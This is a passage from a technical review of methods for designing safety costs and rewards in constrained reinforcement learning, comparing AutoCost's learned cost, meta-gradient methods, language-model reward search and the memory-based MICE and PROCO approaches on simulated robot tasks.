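Suppose the summed cost is 5, the limit is zero and the largest predicted reduction is 8. The real cost cannot fall to zero, but CPO's linear approximation predicts that it can, so CPO looks for reward among the steps that appear to meet the limit. As the policy approaches the lowest cost it can reach, the gradient shrinks. If the largest predicted reduction drops to 2, no step appears to meet the limit, and CPO takes a step that only lowers cost.

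CPO presumably made enough updates of the first kind to learn the easier tasks, since He and colleagues single out Doggo as the robot on which it got no meaningful reward. Their curves don't distinguish between the two kinds of update. The balance between the two would depend on the size of the trust region as well as the cost function, so changing $\delta$ might produce a different result with the same IC4SRL.

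PPO-Lagrangian has a different problem because its multiplier $\lambda$ never stops rising. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and increases by 0.05 per unit of summed cost, and the summed cost levels off at 10, then $\lambda$ rises by 0.5 per batch, reaching 50 after 100 batches and 100 after 200. The penalty for being near a hazard doubles over the second 100 batches, although the hazard is no more dangerous.

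The final policy therefore depends on when training stops. A run twice as long could produce a more cautious agent that earns less reward, even if the shorter run's curves looked flat at the end. This also affects the search, which ranked candidates by the policies they had produced when training ended.

### What is left of the bi-level problem

If no policy meets the limit, the inner problem has no solution and the outer problem has nothing to score. What AutoCost computes is closer to

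$$\min_\theta\; J_{ex}\big(\mathcal{A}_K(\theta)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_K(\theta)$ is the policy that a particular learner produces after $K$ training steps with cost function $\theta$. This problem makes sense whether or not any policy meets the limit. It also makes the result depend openly on the learner, its settings and the length of training.

A policy that met the zero limit on the sum would have no extrinsic cost, but no policy meets it. The constraint therefore no longer supports the claim that IC4SRL is safe, and the only evidence for that claim is He and colleagues' measurements of violations.

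A designer could fix the original problem by replacing the sigmoid with a function that reaches zero, such as $\max(0, x)$ with an upper cap. The cost on open ground would then be zero wherever $x$ is negative, and a policy that kept its distance could meet the limit. It is unclear whether agents would still reach zero violations, because the change also removes the constant pressure to reduce cost.

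He et al. interpret the gap between the two curves as a sign that a more conservative cost is the key to zero violations. The gap is equally consistent with the agent staying under pressure to reduce cost because it never reaches the limit. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Fitted to two learners and one simulator

He and colleagues say the choice of learners limits how far IC4SRL will carry over. They say the simulator does too, because the cost is tied to the properties and features of Safety Gym.

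The tests varied the task, the obstacle and the robot, but they used only two learners, both of which had also been used in the search. The obvious missing experiment is to test a third learner, because Booth and colleagues found that a reward chosen for one algorithm can work poorly for another. This would require only ordinary training runs, since IC4SRL already exists.

The dependence on the simulator begins with the sensors. Safety Gym, by Ray and colleagues, has two kinds of lidar. The natural kind traces rays through the simulated scene, as a physical sensor would. The default "pseudo-lidar" goes through the list of objects and fills in a value for each direction. Ray and colleagues prefer it because it behaves better with some kinds of object. A real lidar is noisy, can't detect objects hidden behind others, and has no separate channel for hazards.

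IC4SRL's weights also depend on how the sensor's readings relate to distance. If a new sensor gave the same reading at twice the distance, the costly border would start twice as far from the hazard and might block the robot's routes. If the readings rose only at close range, the border could become too narrow to give useful warning. Recalibrating the readings might fix either problem, but the designer would have to notice it first.

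Even within Safety Gym, the test in the original setting is not fully separate from the search. Ray and colleagues randomise the layout at the start of every episode but don't divide the layouts into training and test sets, so the new agents encountered the same kind of layouts that were used to select IC4SRL. The other five settings are a better test because they weren't used in that selection.

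As of October 2026, there appears to be no published independent replication of the IC4SRL results. Without public code, another group would probably have to repeat the search, with its 700 training runs, and would end up with a different function. Repeating the search would test AutoCost as a method, which is arguably more useful than testing one set of 41 numbers, but it would take a lot of computation.

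### Scoring candidates on separate environments

One response to overfitting is to train agents in one environment and score the candidates in others. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for rewards. Its method, GERS, has the same two loops as AutoCost but does not involve safety costs.

The inner loop trains a PPO agent in a single simulated environment with ordinary physics. Its reward is

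$$\hat r_\nu(s,a) = r(s,a) + \langle \nu, \phi(s,a)\rangle,$$

where $r$ is the original reward, $\phi(s,a)$ lists the normalised state and action values, and $\nu$ holds one weight for each. The outer loop tests the trained agent in 25 validation environments in which two physical properties, such as the mass of the robot's torso and the friction of the floor, range from 0.1 to 3 times their normal values. It scores the agent by the original reward, averaged over four episodes in each environment, and never trains on what happened there. An evolution strategy called CMA-ES uses the scores to propose better weights. It draws each generation from a probability distribution and shifts the distribution towards the candidates that did well.

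After the search, Usaratniwart and colleagues tested the final agent in 100 environments not used for training or scoring. They compared it with plain PPO, trained only in the ordinary environment, and with domain randomisation, which trains directly on a varied set of environments, here the training environment and all 25 validation environments. Each entry is the mean return over five trials, with the standard deviation.

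| Task | PPO | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

GERS had a higher average than PPO on all four tasks. It was ahead of domain randomisation on two tasks and behind on the other two. Scores in the validation and test environments rose together, with no sign that the search had overfitted to the validation set. The agents still did well on most tasks when Usaratniwart and colleagues pushed one physical property beyond the range used in the search, but they did much worse when both properties went far beyond it.

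None of these differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, according to an appendix to the paper. The corrected threshold was $0.05/8 = 0.00625$, and the lowest $p$-value for GERS against PPO was 0.0079, on Inverted Pendulum and Hopper. But with only five trials per method, no result could have passed. The rank test gives its smallest possible $p$-value when every trial of one method beats every trial of the other, and that value is $2/\binom{10}{5} = 2/252 \approx 0.0079$. So on those two tasks, every GERS trial beat every PPO trial. Six trials per method would have lowered the smallest possible value to about 0.002, which is below the threshold.

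A more serious doubt is whether the evolved reward weights caused the gain. In every generation, GERS trains 60 agents and starts the next 60 from the one with the best validation score. Repeatedly keeping the best of 60 over 100 generations could improve the agent even if the reward weights had no effect. Usaratniwart and colleagues raise this possibility and propose testing it by running the same procedure with the original reward. The full search also takes about 490 million training steps, against 30 million for the PPO agent, although they report that PPO's performance had levelled off by then.

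AutoCost is less open to that objection, because He and colleagues kept only the cost function from the search and trained new agents with IC4SRL. A lucky agent from the search therefore could not have been among those tested. Generalisation also has a different meaning in each paper. GERS tests a finished agent in an unfamiliar environment, while the IC4SRL tests use a finished cost function to train a new agent in an unfamiliar environment.

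AutoCost could add validation environments with either approach. Training both learners with each candidate in four settings instead of one would raise the search from 700 training runs to 2,800. Training once and then testing the agents in altered surroundings, as GERS does, would add only test episodes. These tests could cover changes in hazard size or floor friction, but not a change of robot, because a policy for Point cannot control Car.

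The score would also need some care, because GERS averages over its validation environments, and an average is a poor guide when the aim is to have no violations anywhere. A candidate whose agents had a cost of 0 in 24 environments and 5 in the last would average 0.2 and rank ahead of one with a cost of 0.3 in all 25. Ranking candidates by their worst environment would reverse that order, but a single worst result is noisier than an average, so each candidate would need more test episodes.

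## Can the search be made cheaper or avoided?

AutoCost needed 700 training runs to find one cost function, because a candidate gets its score only after agents have finished training with it.

Researchers have tried to reduce the computation this kind of search needs by using gradients to adjust the function while a single agent trains, by having language models propose the candidates, and by computing an intrinsic cost directly from the agent's own violations. Most of the work with gradients and language models concerns rewards, so how well it would carry over to safety costs is partly guesswork.

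### Differentiating through an update

Zheng and colleagues used gradients to learn an intrinsic reward within one training run. The same calculation works for a cost. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the intrinsic cost, as before, and let $w$ be the parameters of the policy. With a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ and step size $\alpha$, one update of a Lagrangian learner is

$$w' = w + \alpha \nabla_w \big[ J_r(w) - \lambda J_{ex}(w) - \lambda J^{\theta}_{in}(w) \big].$$

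Only the last term depends on $\theta$, so a small change in the cost function changes the new policy by

$$\frac{\partial w'}{\partial \theta} = -\alpha \lambda \, \nabla_\theta \nabla_w J^{\theta}_{in}(w).$$

The outer loss is whatever the designer wants the new policy to minimise, here its extrinsic cost $J_{ex}(w')$. The chain rule joins the two:

$$\frac{d J_{ex}(w')}{d\theta} = \nabla_{w'} J_{ex}(w')^{\top} \, \frac{\partial w'}{\partial \theta}.$$

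This is the one-step meta-gradient. It gives a direction for every parameter of the cost function at once, after a single policy update.

Suppose a policy has one parameter, the clearance $w$ that a robot keeps from a hazard, measured from 0 to 1. Each unit of clearance reduces the reward by 2 and the extrinsic cost by 0.5. The intrinsic cost is $\theta(1-w)$, $\lambda$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The update is then $w' = w + 0.1(\theta - 1.5)$, so the robot moves closer to the hazard whenever $\theta$ is below 1.5. Raising $\theta$ by one unit adds 0.1 to the new clearance, which lowers the extrinsic cost by 0.05. The meta-gradient is therefore −0.05, and a gradient descent step raises $\theta$.

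The calculation doesn't require a formula for the simulator. A learner estimates $\nabla_w J^\theta_{in}$ from the actions it took and the intrinsic costs that followed. It differentiates that estimate with respect to $\theta$ by replacing each intrinsic cost with its gradient, which is easy to compute for a small neural network.

The outer loss is the weak point because if a batch contains no violations, the estimated slope of $J_{ex}$ is zero and $\theta$ doesn't change. Such batches become more common as the policy gets safer, so the meta-gradient relies on the same sparse signal that made an intrinsic cost attractive.

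An outer loss made up only of extrinsic cost also favours a robot that never moves. Adding reward to the loss would fix that, but someone would then have to decide how much reward offsets a violation. AutoCost avoids this decision by ranking candidates on safety first and reward second, but a ranking has no gradient, so gradient descent can't optimise it directly.

### Learned weights and learned learning rates

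Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start from a shaping reward that a person has already written, meaning an extra reward meant to speed up learning. They don't assume that it is any good. Their method learns how much to trust it in each situation:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z_\theta(s,a)\, f(s,a),$$

where $f$ is the handwritten shaping reward and $z_\theta$ is a learned weight. The policy trains on $\tilde r$, and the weights train on the true reward $r$ that the updated policy earns. In one task, an agent balances a pole on a cart and receives a true reward of −1 only when the pole falls. The shaping reward adds 0.1 whenever the agent pushes in the direction that the pole is leaning. Other tests supplied a harmful shaping reward on purpose. Hu and colleagues report that their algorithms made good use of helpful shaping rewards and learned to ignore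 harmful ones, or even to turn them into useful ones, which a negative weight can do.

The same form might also make a handwritten cost usable. A weight that fell to zero on open ground would confine the clipped distance cost to areas near hazards, where it was useful. But the weight would have to stay non-negative. Otherwise the sum could fall below the extrinsic cost and loosen the constraint.

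Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, apply meta-gradients to a constrained problem, but they leave the cost function alone. Their main algorithm, MetaL, tunes how fast the Lagrange multiplier moves. In this report's notation, the multiplier update is

$$\lambda' = \max\big\{0,\; \lambda + \alpha_1 e^{\eta} (J_c - d)\big\},$$

and $\eta$ is the number that MetaL learns. Raising $\eta$ from 0 to 1 makes the multiplier move about 2.7 times as fast.

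The outer loss in MetaL is the squared error of a critic that predicts reward minus $\lambda'$ times cost. Calian and colleagues tried several losses and kept this one because it performed best. When the critic's own learning rate is small, the resulting change in $\eta$ is roughly proportional to

$$\delta \cdot c(s,a) \cdot (J_c - d),$$

where $\delta$ is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. If the agent is over its limit and does better than expected on a costly step, the multiplier speeds up. If it does worse than expected, the multiplier slows down. Steps without any cost contribute nothing, so this signal also disappears when violations are rare.

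Calian and colleagues report that MetaL consistently beat its competitors on four simulated control tasks, including one method that adjusted the multiplier at a fixed rate and one that kept it constant. They designed MetaL for soft constraints, whose violation is undesirable but not catastrophic, and for limits that may be too low for any policy to meet. A collision limit of zero is very different from a soft constraint. At zero, $\lambda$ still can't fall, and MetaL could only change how fast it rises. They also describe a variant, MeSh, which uses meta-gradients to give the reward-shaping function more flexibility and is therefore closer to a learned cost.

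### Why one step can mislead

A one-step meta-gradient gives a cost function credit only for its effect on the next policy, even though some effects fade quickly and others build up over hundreds of updates. Suppose a designer can strengthen either a penalty on speed, which slows the robot at once, or a penalty on passing close to hazards, which gradually teaches it to keep farther away from them. The numbers below are invented.

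| Penalty | Safety gain after one update | Share of the gain that survives each later update | Total gain in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.0 | 50% | 2 |
| Passing close | 0.1 | 99% | 10 |

The totals assume that the penalty acts at every update, so they are $1/(1-0.5)$ and $0.1/(1-0.99)$. The one-step gradient is ten times as large for the speed penalty, although the other penalty is five times as useful in the end. Researchers call this short-horizon bias. In safety problems it probably favours costs that make an agent slow down or stop, because these reduce violations fastest. AutoCost doesn't have this bias, because it scores cost functions only after training converges.

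Hu and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Their simplest meta-gradient treats the old policy as unrelated to the shaping weights, even though earlier weights helped to produce it. An incremental version carries the old influence forward:

$$\frac{\partial w_{k+1}}{\partial \theta} = (I + \alpha H_k)\,\frac{\partial w_k}{\partial \theta} + \text{the direct effect of } \theta \text{ on this update}.$$

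Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_k$ describes how the policy gradient changes as the policy changes. The factor $I + \alpha H_k$ corresponds to the surviving share in the table. For a policy with 10,000 parameters, writing out that matrix in full would take 100 million entries. Errors in estimating it also carry over from one update to the next.

Meta-gradients are also somewhat less convenient than AutoCost, which can use any constrained learner unmodified, because they need a differentiable update rule. PPO-Lagrangian is a reasonable fit. CPO is awkward because it switches to a different formula when no nearby policy meets the cost limit, and it shortens steps whose safety cost turns out too high.

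The resulting cost function may also be harder to reuse. It changes throughout the run, so its final version suits an agent that has already learned most of what it needs, and a new agent trained on it from scratch might do worse. A designer could check this with a few extra runs, as He and colleagues did when they trained new agents with IC4SRL.

### Having a language model write the candidates

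AutoCost mutates a network by adding random numbers to it, then tests the result. A language model can instead read a description of the task, write a reward function as code, and revise it based on the training results. Eureka, an early system of this kind, has a model write several functions at once and keeps the best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm presses a button. The model wrote eight reward functions, and a PPO agent trained on each for a million steps. The best agent succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded.

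Even a good model evidently can't predict which of its cost functions will work, so the search still has to include the compute-intensive step of training agents on them. Any savings in compute have to come from needing fewer candidates.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RF-Agent*, try to get more from each candidate by arranging all of them in a tree. Each node holds a reward function, the reasoning behind it, its score and a record of training. To choose which node to develop next, RF-Agent goes down the tree and picks the child with the highest value of

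$$\frac{Q - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \kappa \left( \sqrt{\frac{2 \log(N_{\text{parent}} + 1)}{N_{\text{child}}}} + v \right).$$

$Q$ reflects the scores of the function and its descendants, $N$ counts visits, and $v$ comes from the language model's prediction of how well the function will train an agent. The square root favours branches with fewer visits. If the parent has 20 visits, the square root is about 0.78 for a child with ten visits and 2.47 for a child with one. The weight $\kappa$ shrinks during the search, which shifts effort from exploring to refining.

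The model then writes a new function in one of five ways. It can change the structure of the parent function, adjust its numerical weights, borrow parts from high-scoring functions elsewhere in the tree, reason about the sequence of changes that led to the parent, or deliberately write something different.

Ning Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent on 17 simulated control tasks, allowing 80 reward functions per search on seven tasks and 512 on the other ten. They compared it with Eureka and with REvolve, which keeps a population of functions and combines them. On the seven tasks, they scaled scores so that 0 is the result of training on the task measure alone and 1 is the result of training on an expert-written reward. The last column below shows the average, recalculated from their published scores without FrankaCabinet, a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet.

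| Method and language model | Average over seven tasks | Average without FrankaCabinet |
|---|---|---|
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| REvolve, GPT-4o | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| Eureka, GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o-mini | 1.70 | 1.25 |

More than half of RF-Agent's top score comes from FrankaCabinet. On that task, the expert's reward reached a success rate of 0.11, only slightly above the 0.04 reached with the bare measure, and dividing by that small gap produces a scaled score of nearly 11. RF-Agent still ranks first without FrankaCabinet, but by a modest margin.

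Ning Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method, RF-Agent, doesn't reduce the need for repeated training. A search of 80 functions is much smaller than AutoCost's search of 350, but a search of 512 is larger. RF-Agent also repeats the search for every task, whereas AutoCost searched once and reused the result.

### The average search fails

All three systems need a score to identify the best agent. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) removes that requirement. Its system, LEARN-Opt, receives only a written description of the robot and its goal. A language model proposes a way to measure success and writes code for it. LEARN-Opt does this three times and chooses the best candidate by majority vote among the three measures.

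Each search ran for five rounds of eight candidates, or 40 training runs, and Cardenoso and Caarls repeated it ten times per task. They then trained new agents on each search's winning function with four random seeds that the search had not used. The last column comes from a variant that chose candidates using human-written measures.

| Task and measure | Simulator's default reward | Average of ten searches | Best of ten searches | Average with human-written measures |
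|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed (higher is better) | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid, speed (higher is better) | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with drawer open (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Cartpole, squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 3.40 | 6.88 |

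On all five tasks, the function a search ended with was, on average, worse than the simulator's default. The same was true of Eureka. These averages include only the winning function from each search, so the typical candidate was presumably worse still. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that a user should run the search several times and keep the best result.

Ten searches of 40 training runs each add up to 400 runs per task, which removes most of the reduction in runs compared with AutoCost. Picking the best of the ten results also requires a trustworthy measure, and Cardenoso and Caarls used human-written ones. A user without such a measure would have to rely on LEARN-Opt's own evaluation again.

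The winning functions' results also depended on chance in training. All 40 runs in a search used the same random seed. LEARN-Opt's best cabinet function kept the drawer open on 82% of steps with that seed but only 52% on average with four other seeds. A user who wants one good policy can keep the one that did well, but the drop matters if the aim is a reusable function, as it is in AutoCost.

Cardenoso and Caarls mostly used GPT-4.1-nano, a small, inexpensive model, and the RF-Agent experiments also used models far weaker than the best available in October 2026. A current model might need fewer attempts. But even a better model couldn't predict how a particular learning algorithm will respond to a function, and Booth and colleagues found that the response varies a great deal between algorithms.

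### What a common test found

Papers in this area use different tasks, models and training budgets, so their claims are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* puts 14 published methods into one framework and compares six of them under matched training budgets. REvolve was the strongest on three of the four task groups, even though Ning Gao and colleagues had reported that their method beat it. Otherwise, no method consistently outperformed another.

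The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks and found a clear benefit from only four. One was to keep the policy from the point in training where it scored highest on its own reward function, instead of the final policy. The others were summarising the feedback to the language model, letting the model see the last four exchanges, and scoring candidates by task success. Extra rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because the model mostly adjusted coefficients after the first few.

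The researchers added a few simple choices to an existing method to build two new methods, which ranked first and second over 21 tasks. They found the combination by trying 24 configurations, each involving complete reward searches, so designing a search that needs little compute can itself take a lot of compute.

High scores did not always mean good behaviour. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but two of the researchers judged all nine unnatural from videos. A handwritten policy that hopped while facing backwards scored about as well.

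The study had only two raters, both of them authors, but the force on the arm doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. That force is also hard to see in a video. The ratings of task completion correlated well with the benchmark scores on simple manipulation tasks (0.78) but only weakly on the care tasks (0.36). A language model that judges safety from images could also miss excessive force. A force sensor and an extrinsic cost with a force limit would catch it.

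### What would change for a safety cost

RF-Agent, LEARN-Opt and the methods in the common test all design rewards. To use them for an intrinsic cost, a designer would leave the reward and the extrinsic cost unchanged and have the model write only the added term. The designer could set any negative values of that term to zero, so that it could tighten the constraint but never loosen it. The inner loop would need a constrained learner, and the outer loop would rank agents by extrinsic cost first and reward second.

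Each candidate would also need more testing, because a few dozen episodes are enough to tell a success rate of 89% from 0%, but not a violation rate of 1% from 0.1%.

Unlike with AutoCost's network, a designer could read a written function and see how far from a hazard the cost begins, and the model could include the robot's speed without anyone enlarging a network. Some candidates could also be rejected before training. CARD, one of the methods in the common test, stores old trajectories and checks whether a new reward function ranks the successful ones above the failures. A similar check could reject any cost that stays at zero until the moment of a recorded violation. Passing it would not guarantee that the cost trains an agent well, but each rejected candidate would save at least one full training run.

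### Computing the cost from remembered violations

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* introduces MICE, a method that needs no outer loop because it builds an intrinsic cost during the agent's only training run. This intrinsic cost is mainly meant to correct cost critics that underestimate cost, but it also signals when the agent is approaching a situation that has gone wrong before.

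After each batch of experience, MICE stores the states in which the agent incurred an extrinsic cost. Shiqing Gao and colleagues call this store a flashbulb memory, after people's vivid memories of shocking events. It holds unsafe states from the previous policy, which stay relevant to the next policy because each update can change the policy only by a limited amount.

A state can contain dozens of numbers, so MICE multiplies it by a fixed matrix of random numbers to get a shorter list. This random projection makes states quicker to compare and roughly preserves the distances between them. In tests without the projection, training took much longer and the agents were no better.

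MICE then measures how close the agent's current state is to its ten nearest neighbours in memory. If $l$ is the distance to a remembered state, their similarity is

$$K = \frac{\xi}{l^2 + \xi}, \qquad \xi = 0.001,$$

and the intrinsic cost is the square root of the sum of the ten similarities:

$$c^I = \sqrt{K_1 + K_2 + \dots + K_{10}}.$$

The table shows how quickly this falls with distance, before MICE rescales it for stable training. For simplicity, all ten neighbours are equally far away.

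| Distance to each neighbour | Similarity $K$ | Intrinsic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.16 |
| 0.03 | 0.53 | 2.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

The cost is higher near several remembered violations than near just one. Ten violations at a distance of 0.1 give a cost of 0.95, while one at that distance and nine far away give about 0.3.

Unlike AutoCost, MICE does not require the designer to select the sensors that relate to hazards, because it compares whole states. However, this means irrelevant readings also affect the distance between states. For example, a robot beside a hazard is in the same danger whether the goal is on its left or its right, but the distance between those two states may be large.

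The cost critic learns from the sum. Its estimate for each state and action moves towards

$$c^E + \beta c^I + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a'),$$

where $c^E$ is the extrinsic cost and $\beta$ sets the weight of the intrinsic cost. MICE adjusts that weight after each update:

$$\beta_{n+1} = \max\Big\{ \gamma^n \Big( \beta_n - \frac{\alpha\, \epsilon_n}{c^I} \Big),\, 0 \Big\}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the critic's step size and $\epsilon_n$ is the critic's estimate minus the true future cost. The true cost is unknown, so MICE uses the discounted cost of trajectories from the current policy instead. With $\beta = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $c^I = 0.5$, the term in brackets rises to 0.7 if the estimate is too low by 1 and falls to 0.3 if it is too high by 1.

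The factor $\gamma^n$ makes the intrinsic cost fade, so that the critic can eventually settle on the true extrinsic cost. Taken literally, the formula makes it fade very fast, because the factors from successive updates multiply. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an unbiased critic, $\beta$ would fall to about 1% of its starting value after 30 updates. The intrinsic cost would then matter mainly early in training, which fits the paper's emphasis on safer exploration. AutoCost's intrinsic cost, by contrast, does not change during training. Fading has an advantage when the cost limit is zero, because the similarity never reaches exactly zero and a permanent intrinsic cost would make the limit unreachable, as IC4SRL's sigmoid does.

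### How well MICE works

The main experiments used eight tasks. In four, a Point or Car robot had to reach goals among hazards or drive in circles without leaving an area. In the other four, simulated robots had to run without breaking a speed limit. Shiqing Gao and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps with six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. They combined MICE with both CPO and PID Lagrangian, and compared it with several other methods, including Sauté and Simmer, which let the agent observe how much of its safety budget remains.

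MICE exceeded the cost limit less than the other methods and got similar or higher reward. On the speed-limit tasks, the paper reports zero constraint violations throughout training. The study's cost limit was 25, so this probably means the average cost stayed under 25, and the robots may still have broken the speed limit at times. On two button-pressing tasks with moving obstacles, MICE kept to the cost limit better than CPO and got comparable reward.

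In an ablation, Shiqing Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 to test whether the memory mattered or whether any added cost would do. Reward fell. There were more violations with 5 than with 3, which might be partly chance but is at least evidence against the idea that a larger penalty is always safer.

A simpler correction is to train two cost critics and use the higher estimate. In a comparison with MICE, this reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it. MICE brought the estimates closer to the true costs and kept to the limit better on the two Goal tasks tested.

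The evidence at a limit of zero comes from one task, Point Goal with eight hazards, where the researchers report that the policy complied. They give a training curve but don't say how many episodes had a violation. The result can't be compared with the SB-TRPO experiments, in which every algorithm still had violations on Goal tasks, because those experiments used a harder level with more hazards.

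There is also reason to expect trouble at zero, because MICE learns what is dangerous from violations, so the agent has to commit some first. If the memory holds only the previous policy's unsafe states, a batch without violations leaves it empty, and the agent loses the warning just when its policy has become nearly safe. The severity depends on how long MICE keeps old states, which the paper's description doesn't make clear. For applications such as driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive, Shiqing Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data instead.

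### Choosing between them

| Approach | Training runs | What a person still decides | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-gradients | One, with extra computation at each update | The form of the cost, the outer loss and a learner that a program can differentiate | A better balance of reward and violations on four tasks with soft constraints, from tuning a learning rate |
| Language-model search | 40 to 512 per search in the reward experiments, and possibly several searches | The task description, the score, the learner and how long to test | None for costs |
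| MICE | One | Which states count as unsafe, the number of neighbours and the learner | Eight tasks at a limit of 25, and one at a limit of zero |

AutoCost takes more computation than MICE, however often a designer reuses its cost function. Training ten policies with IC4SRL takes ten runs on top of the 700 that produced it, while training ten with MICE takes ten runs in total, plus the time to search the memory. The longer search is therefore justified only if it produces safer policies. He and colleagues do have the stronger evidence at a limit of zero, which eleven of twelve combinations of learner and setting reached.

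MICE's published comparisons don't include IC4SRL, and the two papers use different tasks and learners. Training both on the same tasks with a cost limit of zero, and counting the episodes with any violation, would take a few dozen ordinary runs. If MICE did as well as IC4SRL, there would be little reason to run AutoCost's search for a new robot.

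## Where can a cost come from when the environment supplies none?

AutoCost and MICE both rely on a simulator to report violations. A robot in a kitchen gets no such reports unless somebody supplies them.

An outer loop has to test for violations especially often. A person judging 100 episodes from each of AutoCost's 700 training runs would have to watch 70,000. It is more practical to ask people for less input and use it to build a function that recognises violations, although that function's mistakes would then affect the outer loop.

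Unlike IC4SRL's cost function, one built from human input usually has to define violations as well as guide training, so an error in it can change what the agent is allowed to do. The likely errors depend on whether people provide a description, labels, demonstrations or comparisons.

### A description turned into code

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the cost function from a description of the rule. Its method, PROCO, is for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and never acts during training.

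PROCO is meant for data with few or no violations. Suppose an operator always stops a robot just before it hits something. The last recorded state is safe, but the robot was moving too fast to stop by itself. Such a state is called infeasible because no action can prevent a violation. A learner trained only on safe data gets no signal to avoid such states.

The language model receives the safety rule, a description of what each number in the robot's observation means, and an instruction to count near-violations as unsafe too. It writes a short Python function that returns 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one.

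PROCO then checks the function against data. The function must flag all of up to 100 known unsafe transitions and between 10% and 30% of the safe data. If it fails, PROCO reports the figures to the model and asks for another version, with at most ten queries. If no version passes, PROCO keeps the one that comes closest to passing.

In one Push task, the rule forbids coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar. The model needed three attempts:

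| Version | Distance from hazard that counts as unsafe | Distance from pillar that counts as unsafe | Safe data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| Second | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| Third | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | Presumably 10–30% |

This is much like the hazard margin that He and colleagues tuned by hand, but PROCO can test each width without training an agent. All ten rounds take about 12 minutes, compared with nearly two hours to train a policy.

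The check on unsafe data is more informative than the check on safe data, which measures how much the function flags but not whether it flags the right states. In a walking-robot task, the rule set a speed limit of 2.3415, but the observation gives only the speed at the end of each step, which can differ from the speed during it. A function with a 5% safety margin flagged 98 of the 100 unsafe transitions and one with a 10% margin flagged 99, so the model widened the margin to 15%.

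Even so, a function that misses 1% of unsafe states would pass a test on 100 randomly chosen unsafe states about 37% of the time. A danger missing from both the description and the unsafe examples is never checked. PROCO also can't handle a rule that depends on something the observations don't reveal.

### Predicting the missing violations

PROCO next generates the violations that its data lack. It trains seven neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and keeps the best five. Starting from recorded states, it adds random noise to the policy's action, predicts the next state, and keeps only the predictions that the cost function flags as violations. In the main experiments, each prediction covers a single step.

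To find infeasible states, PROCO estimates the worst violation ahead, whereas an ordinary cost critic estimates the total cost. Let $h(s)$ be positive if the function flags state $s$, and zero or negative otherwise. The estimate moves towards

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{h(s),\; \max_{s' \in \hat T(s,a)} \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\Big\},$$

where $\hat T(s,a)$ is the set of next states that the networks predict. The minimum assumes that the agent will choose its safest next action, and the maximum over $s'$ takes the most pessimistic prediction. A state is infeasible if its estimate is positive even for the best action.

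If $h$ is 1 for flagged states and −1 for the rest, and a violation is unavoidable within $t$ steps, the estimate is at least $-1 + 2\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this bound is positive for $t$ up to 68, so the estimate can give warning 68 steps before a violation.

Xue and colleagues prove that the method finds every infeasible state if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 and two assumptions hold. First, every infeasible state must lead to a violation within some fixed number of steps, whatever the agent does. Second, the predictions must always include the true next state, which they acknowledge is rarely the case.

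A second theorem allows for prediction error. It lowers the guaranteed estimate by $\gamma^t\, t K \delta$ for a violation $t$ steps ahead, where $\delta$ bounds the error and $K$ measures how strongly $h$ responds to a change in the distribution of states. This reduction is the reason for a cautious cost function, whose wider border leaves fewer predicted steps between flagged states and infeasible ones.

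The experiments support that reasoning. When Xue and colleagues extended the predictions from one step to five, the average cost rose from 0.60 to 4.41. Nearly all the increase came from the Point and Car robots, whose movements were harder to predict.

Both theorems take $h$ as given, so they offer no assurance that the language model's function matches the rule.

### What "over 400%" means

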